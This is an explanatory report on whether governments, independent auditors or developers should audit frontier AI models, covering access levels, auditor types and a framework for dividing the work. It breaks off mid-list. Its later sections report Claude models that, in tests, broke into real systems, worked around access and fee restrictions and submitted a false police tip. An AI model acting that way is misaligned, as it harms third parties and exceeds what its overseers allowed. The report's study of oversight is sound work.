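# Who should audit frontier AI models: governments, independent auditors or the developers

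## What an audit of a frontier AI model involves and who can do it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job. Frontier models are built by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An audit checks whether a developer's models and working practices are as safe and secure as the developer claims. The developer itself, an outside private organisation or a government could carry out the audit.

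*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier as other models improve. The paper prefers capability to computing power or money spent as the measure because capability bears more directly on risk. It also limits "developer" to companies that train models or substantially extend them. A bank that builds a chatbot on top of an OpenAI model falls outside the definition, since the bank does not control what the underlying model can do.

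### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers can check whether a new model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year of testing models for the British government, describes one common method, the "capture the flag" challenge. Testers hide a flag in a target computer system, give the model software tools and leave it to work out how to reach the flag. A program can score the attempt because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The institute (AISI) then compares the score with those of experts, novices or other leading models, because the score alone gives little idea of the danger.

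An audit covers what the company does with the score. An auditor would check whether the developer had decided beforehand what score would make it strengthen the model's safeguards or hold back the release, whether the model reached that score, and whether the company then did what it had said it would. AISI favours thresholds of this kind, and favours deciding in advance which results count as crossing them. Two of the questions in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a set of recommendations from an agency of the US Commerce Department, also apply here: whether a system's controls are as the company claims, and whether somebody inside the company with enough authority, and no direct part in building the system, reviewed it.

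An evaluation and an audit can therefore give opposite results. A model may be alarmingly good at breaking into networks while its developer passes the audit, because the company discovered this and withheld the model. Another model may get a reassuring score on a test too weak for a competent auditor to rely on.

Tests can miss some of a model's abilities unless testers draw them out with better prompts, extra tools, further training or more computing power, a process known as elicitation. The AI Security Institute wrote that its methods had "a long way to go" before they came close to what a determined attacker could get from a model. Its testers also found that performance varied greatly across areas of cyber work, so a poor result in one area did not rule out strong performance in another. For such reasons, the institute considered the science too young for evaluations to certify a system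 as safe.

An audit is generally a check of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices against a standard, and it may include evaluations, but definitions vary. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for work by outsiders who see confidential information. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, also include exploratory testing and continuous monitoring, and they count a developer's own staff among the possible auditors. A promised "audit" can therefore be anything from a week of test questions to a long inspection of the whole company.

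### What auditors examine, and the steps they take

Stein and colleagues divide the work by its object: the model, the developer's security and the developer's governance.

Audits of the model range from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, through adversarial tests, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, to studies of how using the model affects people and institutions. Stein and colleagues asked eleven people at developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work such audits would take in a near future in which the risks proved serious. The resulting estimates were one to three people working for a week to run benchmarks on one model, and ten to 100 people working for a month to do expert adversarial testing. These figures are rough because there were so few respondents, but the gap between them is large enough that it would remain even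 if they were off by a good deal.

Security audits examine the defences around the model and the company's data. Auditors may try to break into the company's systems or test how its staff respond to an intrusion. Governance audits rely mostly on documents and interviews to find out who may approve a release, how the company ranks its risks, and what it would do in an emergency.

Testing only the model misses risks that depend on how the developer secures and uses it. A chatbot's refusals on the developer's website protect nobody if a thief copies the model and removes them. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can cause harm without being released, since developers also use their models internally. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models and makes safety decisions.

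Every audit has the same steps, whatever it examines. Somebody chooses the standard and the methods, somebody collects the evidence, and somebody judges the evidence and writes the report. In the cyberattack example, devising the audit means working out which kinds of attack matter and writing challenges that resemble them. Collecting evidence means running the model through those challenges and gathering the company's records of what it did afterwards. Just connecting the test to the model can take a lot of engineering. Judging the evidence means deciding whether the results are good enough, whether to run more tests, and what the company should fix.

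One organisation need not do all of this. For example, AISI wrote a software framework called Inspect for its own tests and published it for other evaluators, so a private tester can collect evidence with tools that a government built. The consequences of an audit depend on how the evidence is judged, so a developer that lets outsiders run the tests but judges the results itself keeps more control than it may appear to.

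### The four kinds of auditor

Stein and colleagues sort auditors mainly by who chooses and pays them.

The developer's own staff can audit the company. A developer-selected auditor is an outside organisation that the company picks and usually pays. A publicly appointed auditor is also a private organisation, such as a business, university or charity, but a public body picks it. A government evaluator is a public body that does the work with its own technical staff, as AISI does. Developer-selected and publicly appointed auditors are both third-party auditors, meaning that they are outside both the developer and the government. (AISI uses "third-party" more loosely and includes itself.) The same non-profit could be developer-selected for one audit and publicly appointed for another, depending on who hired it.

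Auditors can be compared on four qualities. Independence is freedom from conflicts of interest. Resources are people, money and computing power, and the ability to add more at short notice. Competence is skill in the particular kind of audit. Access is how much of the necessary evidence the auditor can obtain. The table gives the typical strengths and weaknesses that Stein and colleagues drew from research on auditing in general.

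| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Weak: they share the company's pressure to cut costs and release products | Ready to hand, but vary with the size of the company | Know the product best; may lack outside expertise, for example on elections or health | Usually the best, unless managers restrict it |
| Developer-selected auditor | At risk: leniency can win repeat business | Can grow quickly with demand | Specialists | Less than a public body's; may need security clearance |
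| Publicly appointed auditor | Stronger, unless it also sells the developer other services | Slower to expand, because public appointment takes time | Specialists | Less than a public body's; may need security clearance |
| Public body | Strong, though politics or the hope of an industry job can weaken it | Slow to expand | Can build it, but may lack niche skills | Can insist on seeing evidence and can handle state secrets |

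Stein and colleagues acknowledge that these are ideal types, and that many publicly appointed auditors in other industries do have conflicts of interest, often because they sell consulting to the firms they audit. The entries can also change. A company can make its internal auditors more independent by having them report to the board instead of to management, and a government can hire staff. The entry for public bodies under "access" needs particular caution, because a government evaluator can insist on evidence only where a law backs it up. Without one, it depends on the developer's goodwill, much as a private auditor does.

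None of the possible auditors in the table is strong in every column. The developer's employees know the model best, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. The people with the least reason to favor the company have to learn about the model from outside.

### Access to the model

How much an outside auditor can learn depends heavily on what the developer lets it see. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains how they apply to AI.

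An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. That is enough to run benchmarks and to try to bypass the safeguards with handwritten prompts.

Grey-box access also gives auditors a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, some of its internal signals, or reasoning that ordinary users never see. Auditors can use this information to target their attacks better, or to tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is performing below its ability.

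White-box access gives an auditor the model's full internals, including its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves. The auditor can train the model further to bring out dormant abilities, calculate which inputs will defeat its safeguards, and study the mechanisms behind its answers.

The boundaries between levels of access are a little blurred. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's written-out reasoning as a possible part of black-box access, so two audits labelled black-box may have had different material to work from.

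Auditors also need more than access to the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Governance auditors rely almost entirely on this information and may never examine the model itself.

Auditors also need enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI had earlier allowed one to two weeks for its lightest, automated tier of testing, including quality checks and the report, and several weeks for its deepest. Its staff may have become faster since, but so little time makes it hard to follow up a surprising result. Access is therefore one of the factors that determine an audit's assurance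 level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

### How the question arose

People proposed auditing AI developers before the institutions that now do it existed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) listed several possible forms, including an independent body with government-backed power to impose penalties, auditing wholly within government, private expert organisations, and internal audits with some results made public. It also noted that there were no established auditing techniques. For some years afterwards, developers mostly tested their own models. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found that companies still did most evaluations of unreleased or proprietary systems in-house and chose what to disclose. Some had invited outside evaluators, but as far as the public knew, those evaluators had little more than black-box access.

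Governments had begun to build their own testing teams by then. AISI dates its work from November 2023; it began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The United States set up a counterpart in 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and this body signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the advocacy group ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By October the centre had been renamed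 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it still calls it CAISI.

Independent evaluators emerged alongside the government teams. METR, a non-profit, developed tests of whether a model could replicate itself without human help, while Apollo Research worked on deception. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testing by AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. But they also found that most outside assessments in early 2026 still relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave assessors greater access, they usually did so under private contracts and could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published.

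In December 2026, six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised under a voluntary accord with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies will select the auditors themselves. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

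## Deciding which parts of an audit to give to whom

The companies that signed the December 2026 accord will choose their own auditors. A government that wanted a say would have to decide which audits to carry out itself, which to give to an auditor it chooses, and which to leave to the companies. Stein and colleagues propose a way to decide, based on how nine other industries divide the work. They first published their proposal in July 2024. In August 2025 they retitled the paper *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations – AISIs?* (AISIs are AI safety institutes, such as the British one) and reworded the abstract to refer mostly to evaluations instead of audits, but they did not change their recommendations.

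### The three steps

The first step is to decide how critical the audit is. Criticality has four components:

- possible harm to outsiders, meaning how severe the harm could be and how exposed people outside the company are to it;
- uncertainty, meaning how poorly people understand and can measure the risk;
- cost of verification, meaning how hard it is to check whether the company follows the rules;
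- sensitivity of information, meaning the damage somebody could do with what the auditor has to see.

A public body or a publicly appointed auditor should do the critical audits. Stein and colleagues would let a company pick its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the tests follow a standard procedure.

The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could acquire them efficiently. This depends mostly on how many audits there will be and how rare the skills are. For example, there are too many new radio devices for a public body to easily inspect them all. Private auditors can do the work when there are many audits and the auditors don't need sensitive information.

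The third step is to match the job to an auditor. The first two steps should have shown whether the audit most needs independence, rare skills, access or staff who can start quickly, and each kind of auditor is typically stronger in some of these than in others. For example, a critical audit that needs rare skills might go to outside specialists whom a public body appoints.

Criticality takes priority over efficiency, so a company cannot choose the auditor for a critical audit on the grounds that its choice would be cheaper. The steps apply mainly to collecting and judging evidence. Stein and colleagues expect all four kinds of auditor to help devise the methods, and developers to help collect evidence whoever is in charge.

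### How nine other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues derived these steps by studying sectors that governments treat as critical infrastructure and in which firms patent inventions quickly. They took one typical product or security system from each sector. Eight of the nine regimes they studied are American, and the ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

They could not measure the four components directly, so they used proxies and rated each component high, medium or low. For cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, they rated possible harm high because the British government's National Risk Register classes a civil nuclear accident as "catastrophic". They judged uncertainty by the number of pages of international technical standards and the share of standards still in draft. Nuclear cybersecurity had more than 2,000 pages, with less than half of the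 standards in draft, so they rated uncertainty medium. They also gave a medium rating to verification, which auditors carry out through inspections and simulations of the plants' defences. They rated sensitivity high because the government restricts access to the information.

The table gives their ratings for all nine regimes. The last column shows how many of the three audit steps (devising the rules, collecting evidence and judging it) involve a public body.

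| Audit regime | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of verification | Sensitivity | Steps involving a public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | High | Medium | Medium | High | All three |
| Aircraft safety | Medium | Medium | High | High | All three |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | All three |
| Large online platforms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | All three |
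| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | Medium | Low | Low | High | Two |
| Power grid cybersecurity | High | Low | Low | High | Devising rules only |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | Devising rules only |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Devising rules only |
| Securities ratings | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Devising rules only |

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies do more of the auditing where criticality is high. That holds at the top and bottom of the table, but less consistently in the middle. A failure of the electricity transmission system is also "catastrophic" in the risk register, yet private auditors do most of the auditing of power grids. Online platforms rate low for harm, but a public body takes part in every step of their audits.

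Sensitivity fits the nine cases worst. Radio devices rate as high as nuclear plants, while medical software, which a government agency audits closely, rates low. (In their main text, Stein and colleagues call the information in radio device audits "less sensitive", which contradicts the rating in their appendix.) There are good reasons to limit who sees dangerous information, but these cases are weak evidence that governments divide audits on that basis.

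The ratings are also rough. Stein and colleagues concede that the cut-offs between high, medium and low are "somewhat arbitrary" and depend on which industries they chose. With only nine cases, moving a cut-off could change the overall findings.

A more serious limitation is that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They describe who does what and assume, following a theory from institutional economics, that oversight works when the overseer's strengths suit the conditions of the industry. The record of these industries is a reason for caution, because a country that copied a division of labour would copy its weaknesses too. Brundage and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work, even though aviation is second from the top of the table. They also cite the collapse of Enron, whose auditors failed in the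 largely private field of company accounting.

### Counting developers to estimate the work

The second step depends on how many audits there will be, which nobody knows. Stein and colleagues use market concentration as a guide. They reason that a market with a few large firms will need fewer audits than one with hundreds of small ones, so a public body could keep up in the concentrated market even if it is slow to hire.

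Their measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard one in economics. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. For frontier AI they assume six firms, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each:

2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,250 + 625 = 1,875

A score above 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index counts as high, so frontier AI, at 1,875, is rated a concentrated market. The market shares behind that score are made up. Stein and colleagues took the number of firms, six, from the EU's list of large online platforms, and they give the platforms the same score. But the rating doesn't depend on the exact shares. Six firms of equal size would still score 1,667, and any market with fewer than ten developers would score above 1,000 however they split it.

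The number of firms is a poor guide to the number of audits. Suppose six developers each release one model a year and each model needs five audits. That is 30 audits a year. If each developer releases a model every month, the total rises to 360, but the index is still 1,875. Stein and colleagues themselves call the volume of audits "highly uncertain". Their figure shows that a government would have few companies to deal with, which helps, but it doesn't measure how much work those companies would create for auditors.

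### What the steps imply for AI

Frontier AI was hard to place among the nine industries. When Stein and colleagues averaged all their ratings, including those for market concentration, rare skills and public attention, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66 out of 3 and securities ratings 1.5. AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86. The range is wide mainly because they left open whether AI could cause a catastrophe or only modest harm, and because some AI audits are much more sensitive than others. Their recommendations are therefore conditional, and someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is far-fetched could follow the same steps and recommend much less government involvement.

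For policymakers who do take the risk seriously, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in model tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, require grey-box or white-box access, and expose sensitive information. (One heading in the paper has "gray- and black-box", but the text below it and the abstract make clear that they mean grey and white.) They suggest a joint team of officials, government-appointed outside experts, and senior people from the developer.

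Private auditors would do most of the rest under public supervision. Auditors in other industries already know how to review a company's governance, and few of the documents they would need for this would endanger the public if they leaked. Black-box benchmarks also need little secret information, and private firms competing for the work might come up with better ones. The public body would accredit the auditors and penalise poor work.

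It is harder to decide who should conduct security audits. Stein and colleagues assign them to private auditors because they are "more standardized", except for some kinds that would expose dangerous information. But earlier in the same paper, they describe current security audits of AI as unstandardised and sensitive. By their own criteria, governments may need to be more involved in the security audits that matter most for frontier AI than the general recommendation suggests.

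The division can also change over time, with a government running a test itself at first and handing it to private auditors later. In several of the nine industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned enough from direct access to write clearer guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. A government that has never run a test itself will find it harder to know what to ask of a private auditor.

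### The case for mostly private auditing

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, both businesses and non-profits, to do most frontier AI auditing under government oversight. They give three main reasons. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people with the technical skills. Governments also adapt slowly to new kinds of model and new risks. And governments will already regulate AI, enforce the rules and set national security policy, so doing most of the auditing too would give them too much power over AI. Private auditors have different incentives from governments and would make different mistakes.

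Under this proposal, governments would still set minimum standards of independence and competence, supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading audits, rather than leave auditing to the market. This arrangement is based on financial auditing, where private firms inspect a company's books and public authorities write the rules.

The two papers disagree about how hard it is for public bodies to acquire the expertise they need. Stein and colleagues accept that public bodies may lack niche skills, but say they have historically built the competence they needed, even when competing with private employers for staff. Brundage and colleagues think that AI makes the usual difficulties especially acute. They don't directly compare government and private testers, and their example of outside testing that finds real problems before release is the work of AISI and CAISI. At least two governments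 can evidently do this work, but it remains unclear whether they could do it for every important model, or whether other governments could do it at all.

Researchers also disagree about how much work auditing will involve. Stein and colleagues think a handful of developers may need few enough audits for a public body to manage. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to continue between releases, because a developer can change a model's tools, filters or instructions at any time and make an audit out of date within days or weeks. If they are right, the workload depends more on how often the products change than on how many companies there are. Stein and colleagues partly address this by proposing that the public body keep a pool of approved outside experts to call on when work piles up.

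None of the three steps takes into account the argument about power, which rests partly on a prediction about how governments would behave and partly on how much one minds the concentration of power even if they behave well. A reader who worries about a government using its access to AI models for its own ends has a reason to prefer private auditors, and no evidence about skill or cost would remove that reason.

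Elsewhere the papers differ mostly in emphasis. Both give governance and much security work to private auditors under public supervision. Brundage and colleagues include government bodies among the possible auditors and think government will probably have to take part in audits at the highest assurance level. Stein and colleagues would let publicly appointed outsiders work on even the most critical tests. The papers share an author, Robert Trager of Oxford, although the 2026 paper says that its authors do not all endorse every claim in it.

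The remaining dispute is over who should lead the dangerous grey-box and white-box tests. Stein and colleagues want a public body directly involved now. In a later paper, from 2026, Brundage and colleagues generally prefer a private lead auditor, with government specialists brought in where needed. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect more business from a large private market, whereas Stein and colleagues are at universities. This doesn't make the arguments for private auditing wrong, but the claims about what governments cannot do deserve independent checking.

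Brundage and colleagues also warn that when the work is divided, an audit can be right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, auditors might find that a developer's best-known product is well controlled and never learn of an internal model with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit, even when specialists do most of the testing. Stein and colleagues' steps are for assigning one audit at a time, so a government that uses them would need to add this role.

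### Who should write the tests

One organisation can write a test and another can run it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) adapt the approach of Stein and colleagues to decide who should write evaluations. Their memo grew out of a workshop, and its conclusions rest on expert judgement rather than on trials of different arrangements.

There are at least four ways to assign the work of writing audit tests. A government institute can write a test in-house, which protects secrets and independence but is expensive and doesn't build skills outside government. It can write the test jointly with contractors, which brings in specialists but requires more coordination. It can give grants to outside groups, which encourages experiments and lets several teams check each other's results, but gives the government less control over quality. Developers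 can also write tests for their own models. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have an interest in writing tests that their models will pass.

Thurnherr and colleagues list eight criteria for choosing among these, although they mention nine in their abstract. Four depend on the risk: the expertise it requires, whether the writers need classified information, how urgent the test is, and how much it matters that the writers want to prevent the harm. The other four depend on the method: how much access to the model the writers need, what the work costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily others can verify that the test works.

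Deciding who should do each part of an audit takes two stages. The first rules out anyone who lacks the necessary skills, clearance, access or money. The second compares the remaining candidates' speed and independence to find the most suitable one. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, it also matters whether a public body would notice a bad test, and how soon.

Depending on the answer to that last question, developers could do some of the testing. A developer could write a bioweapons test that is too easy and get a reassuring score. But if the company documents how it built the test and outside researchers can repeat it, they would probably notice the flaw, and the conflict of interest would do less damage. If a serious harm could happen soon and no good test for it exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would put urgency above other considerations and give the job to whoever can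 finish first.

Much of the work on biological risk, they note, needs no security clearance even though the subject is dangerous, because it tests whether a model can help with ordinary laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Test writers can need more access if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because misusers will then be able to retrain the model and the test writers must be able to do the same. Since weights can also leak, it may sometimes be wise to test a closed model as if its weights were going to be published.

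Writing a test and running it can be hard to separate. Whoever interprets the results may need to know in detail how the test was developed, and drawing out a model's abilities by hand can mean adjusting the test to each model. The test's writers then need nearly as much access as the people who run it, so it may be simpler to give both jobs to the same organisation.

### Sorting the audits of one release

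Imagine a developer that is about to release a model through its website and to business customers. It will keep the weights private. Its safety policy says it will hold back any model that could give substantial help to somebody making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. A government wants four checks, and it could reasonably assign them like this:

| Check | Who writes the test or standard | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it |
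|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons test with safeguards removed | Government evaluator | Government evaluator, with cleared outside biologists and the developer's engineers | Government evaluator |
| Black-box cyber test | Outside groups on public grants; the developer may add tests that others can verify | Publicly appointed auditor | Publicly appointed auditor |
| Security of the weights | Public body, with advice from security firms | Publicly appointed security firm; government specialists for attacks by foreign states | The security firm and government specialists together |
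| Review of release decisions | Public body | Accredited auditor that the developer selects | The same auditor, with a public body able to reopen the case |

The bioweapons test is the easiest to assign, and it should go to government. The possible harm is enormous, the testers may need classified information about dangerous pathogens, and their findings could serve as instructions. They also need white-box access to remove the model's refusals and bring out its full capabilities. The developer will need only one such test for each major model, so speed of hiring matters less. Thurnherr and colleagues also assign a very similar test to government. A country with no capable evaluator of its own could appoint outside specialists with security clearance, or ask an institute in a country where frontier developers are based to run the test.

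The answer would differ for a human uplift study, another kind of biological test, in which researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. If the study uses only unclassified information, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest funding several outside groups to design it and perhaps requiring developers to design some tests as well.

Private auditors can do the cyber testing because plenty of experts work outside government, much of the information is unclassified, and a black-box test needs no special access. But Thurnherr and colleagues rate the harm as large, the risk as highly uncertain and the methods as barely standardised. Under the condition that Stein and colleagues set, those ratings rule out an auditor chosen by the developer, so a public body should appoint one. The test should move to the government evaluator if it comes to require access to the model's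 hidden reasoning, or if the targets include undisclosed flaws in real infrastructure.

The security check is harder to assign. Companies already hire specialist firms to break into their systems, and a government would struggle to employ as many testers. But the firms' report would list ways to steal the model. A firm that has security clearances and answers to a public body seems the best compromise. Government specialists would join it to imitate foreign intelligence services, whose methods they are more likely to know. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen. The check should therefore cover the machines used for training and the places where the company stores its weights, as well as the service that customers see.

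The review of release decisions needs people who can read company records and conduct interviews, and such people are fairly common. A leak might embarrass the developer or help a competitor, but it would not help anybody build a weapon. So by Stein and colleagues' criteria, the developer could choose the auditor. But the executives under review may also decide whether to hire that auditor again, so the public body in the table sets the questions and can reopen the case. A government that did not trust this arrangement could appoint the auditor itself and accept some delay.

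The release review also depends on the other three checks. Its auditor has to find out whether the model crossed the developer's bioweapons threshold, but may not be allowed to read the report on that test. The government evaluator could share just the result, how confident it is, and the exact version of the model it tested. The lead auditor would then have to confirm that the company is releasing that version, with the same safeguards and tools. Without a lead auditor, the company could release a model that none of the four teams had tested, even if they all did good work.

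## What developers can establish about their own models

A developer can test its models before anyone else, including during training. It has the weights, the training data and the logs of what the models have done. It also has more computing power than outside testers and employs many of the field's specialists.

Anthropic relied on these advantages in the summer of 2026, when it searched for more cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search covered about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. An outside evaluator would not have had the transcripts or, in most cases, the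 computing power to read so many.

The developer may also be the only one able to test a model that its employees already use but that it has not released. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks mostly leave out the risks of this internal use.

### What system cards cover

Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a document that usually accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes tests run before release, including those that the company's own safety policy requires. The card that Anthropic later published for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an idea of the range:

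- On biology, Anthropic kept the same safeguards as for the previous model, and admitted some uncertainty about the judgement behind this.
- On automated AI research, it rated the risk as low because the model was still well below the company's own researchers and engineers. Tests by METR gave consistent results.
- On cyberattacks, it found that Fable 5.1 and its sister model, Mythos 5.1, were the most capable models it had released.
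- On alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low.

System cards can include unflattering results. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported shortcomings in child safety. It had largely dealt with them by changing the model's standing instructions on its own website, claude.ai. Other businesses build products on the same model with their own instructions, so the weakness could still affect those products. Anthropic said it was working on a fix in training.

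Outsiders can repeat some of a developer's tests once the model is on sale, but other findings depend on evidence that only the company has. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude has sped up the company's research without seeing how its researchers work, so even a sceptical auditor starts from Anthropic's own account.

### The incentive problem

The company that runs the tests also makes money from releasing the model. If it has finished training an expensive model and expects a competitor to release one next month, it loses sales, and perhaps its lead, with every further week of testing.

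The company chooses the tests, so it can leave out a risk that would be awkward to find, or put little effort into drawing out the model's full capabilities. It also sets the pass mark and can move it. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This means a competitor's carelessness can lower OpenAI's standard, though one company holding back alone may not make the world much safer.

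A developer that tests its own model also judges the results and decides what to publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely show the conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. This process can go wrong without anyone lying, because a tired team with a launch date can settle every doubtful result in favour of release and believe each decision was reasonable.

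Journalists have documented several cases in which testing was short or the safety report late:

| Date | What happened | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, employees told the Washington Post | It did not cut corners, though the launch was stressful for its teams |
| March 2025 | Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a model card, its equivalent of a system card | The release was experimental, and Google had already tested the model for safety |
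| April 2025 | OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months, people involved told the Financial Times | Automated tests had made the work more efficient, and the company balanced speed with thoroughness |
| April 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it did not need one |

The replies are plausible, because automation may cut a month of manual testing to an afternoon, so the number of days proves little on its own. But outsiders could not check whether the faster tests were as good. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, each developer also decided what counted as a proper release or a frontier model, and therefore when it owed the public a report.

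### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are the best recent evidence of what developers can find by examining their own models. The first came on 30 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and an internal research model were among those that had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

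Anthropic initially found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or worse severity. Its own staff discovered the gap, but they might not have done so if they hadn't been preparing files for an outsider.

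The discoveries changed Anthropic's view of its models. The Opus 5 card, published six days before the first disclosure, had repeated an earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because the incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic deserves credit for revising the rating, but the earlier rating had come from the same kind of internal assessment, when the company's records already contained the evidence against it.

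Anthropic then widened the review to milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

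Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test on 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the site's form as though it might know something about a murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

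Anthropic did not learn of the tip until 28 September, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026), although Landymore gives the date as 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip "unacceptable". By CBS News' date, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. The company could have told the police sooner, but its main failure was in monitoring a test that it was running itself. A spam filter that Anthropic had nothing to do with kept the tip from wasting a detective's time.

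The October report also omits figures needed to judge how common such behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of test runs affected. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons to withhold names, but they don't explain the missing figures. An auditor with confidential access could have checked both the names and the figures.

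Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools work reliably. Rijo reports that the tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these cases, and the tools will also have to catch cases it doesn't know about. The review was still going on in October, and Anthropic expected to report more.

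### How internal audit differs from a safety team

A safety team designs and runs tests, builds safeguards and advises on releases. Internal auditors check that work. They would ask whether a cyber test measured what the safety team thought it did, whether the safeguards were switched on, and whether the executive who approved the release had seen the results. Banks and listed companies have had internal auditors for decades, and Gomez and colleagues describe how an AI developer could adopt the practice.

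The most important difference between a safety team and internal audit is whom they report to. A safety team usually answers to executives who are also responsible for releasing products. The head of internal audit reports to the board, which approves the list of audits for the coming year, so executives find it harder to drop an audit that might embarrass them. Auditors also can't take part in the work they check, so an engineer who moves from the safety team to internal audit should wait before auditing safeguards they helped design.

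Internal audit also has a wider scope. Gomez and colleagues divide it into three levels:

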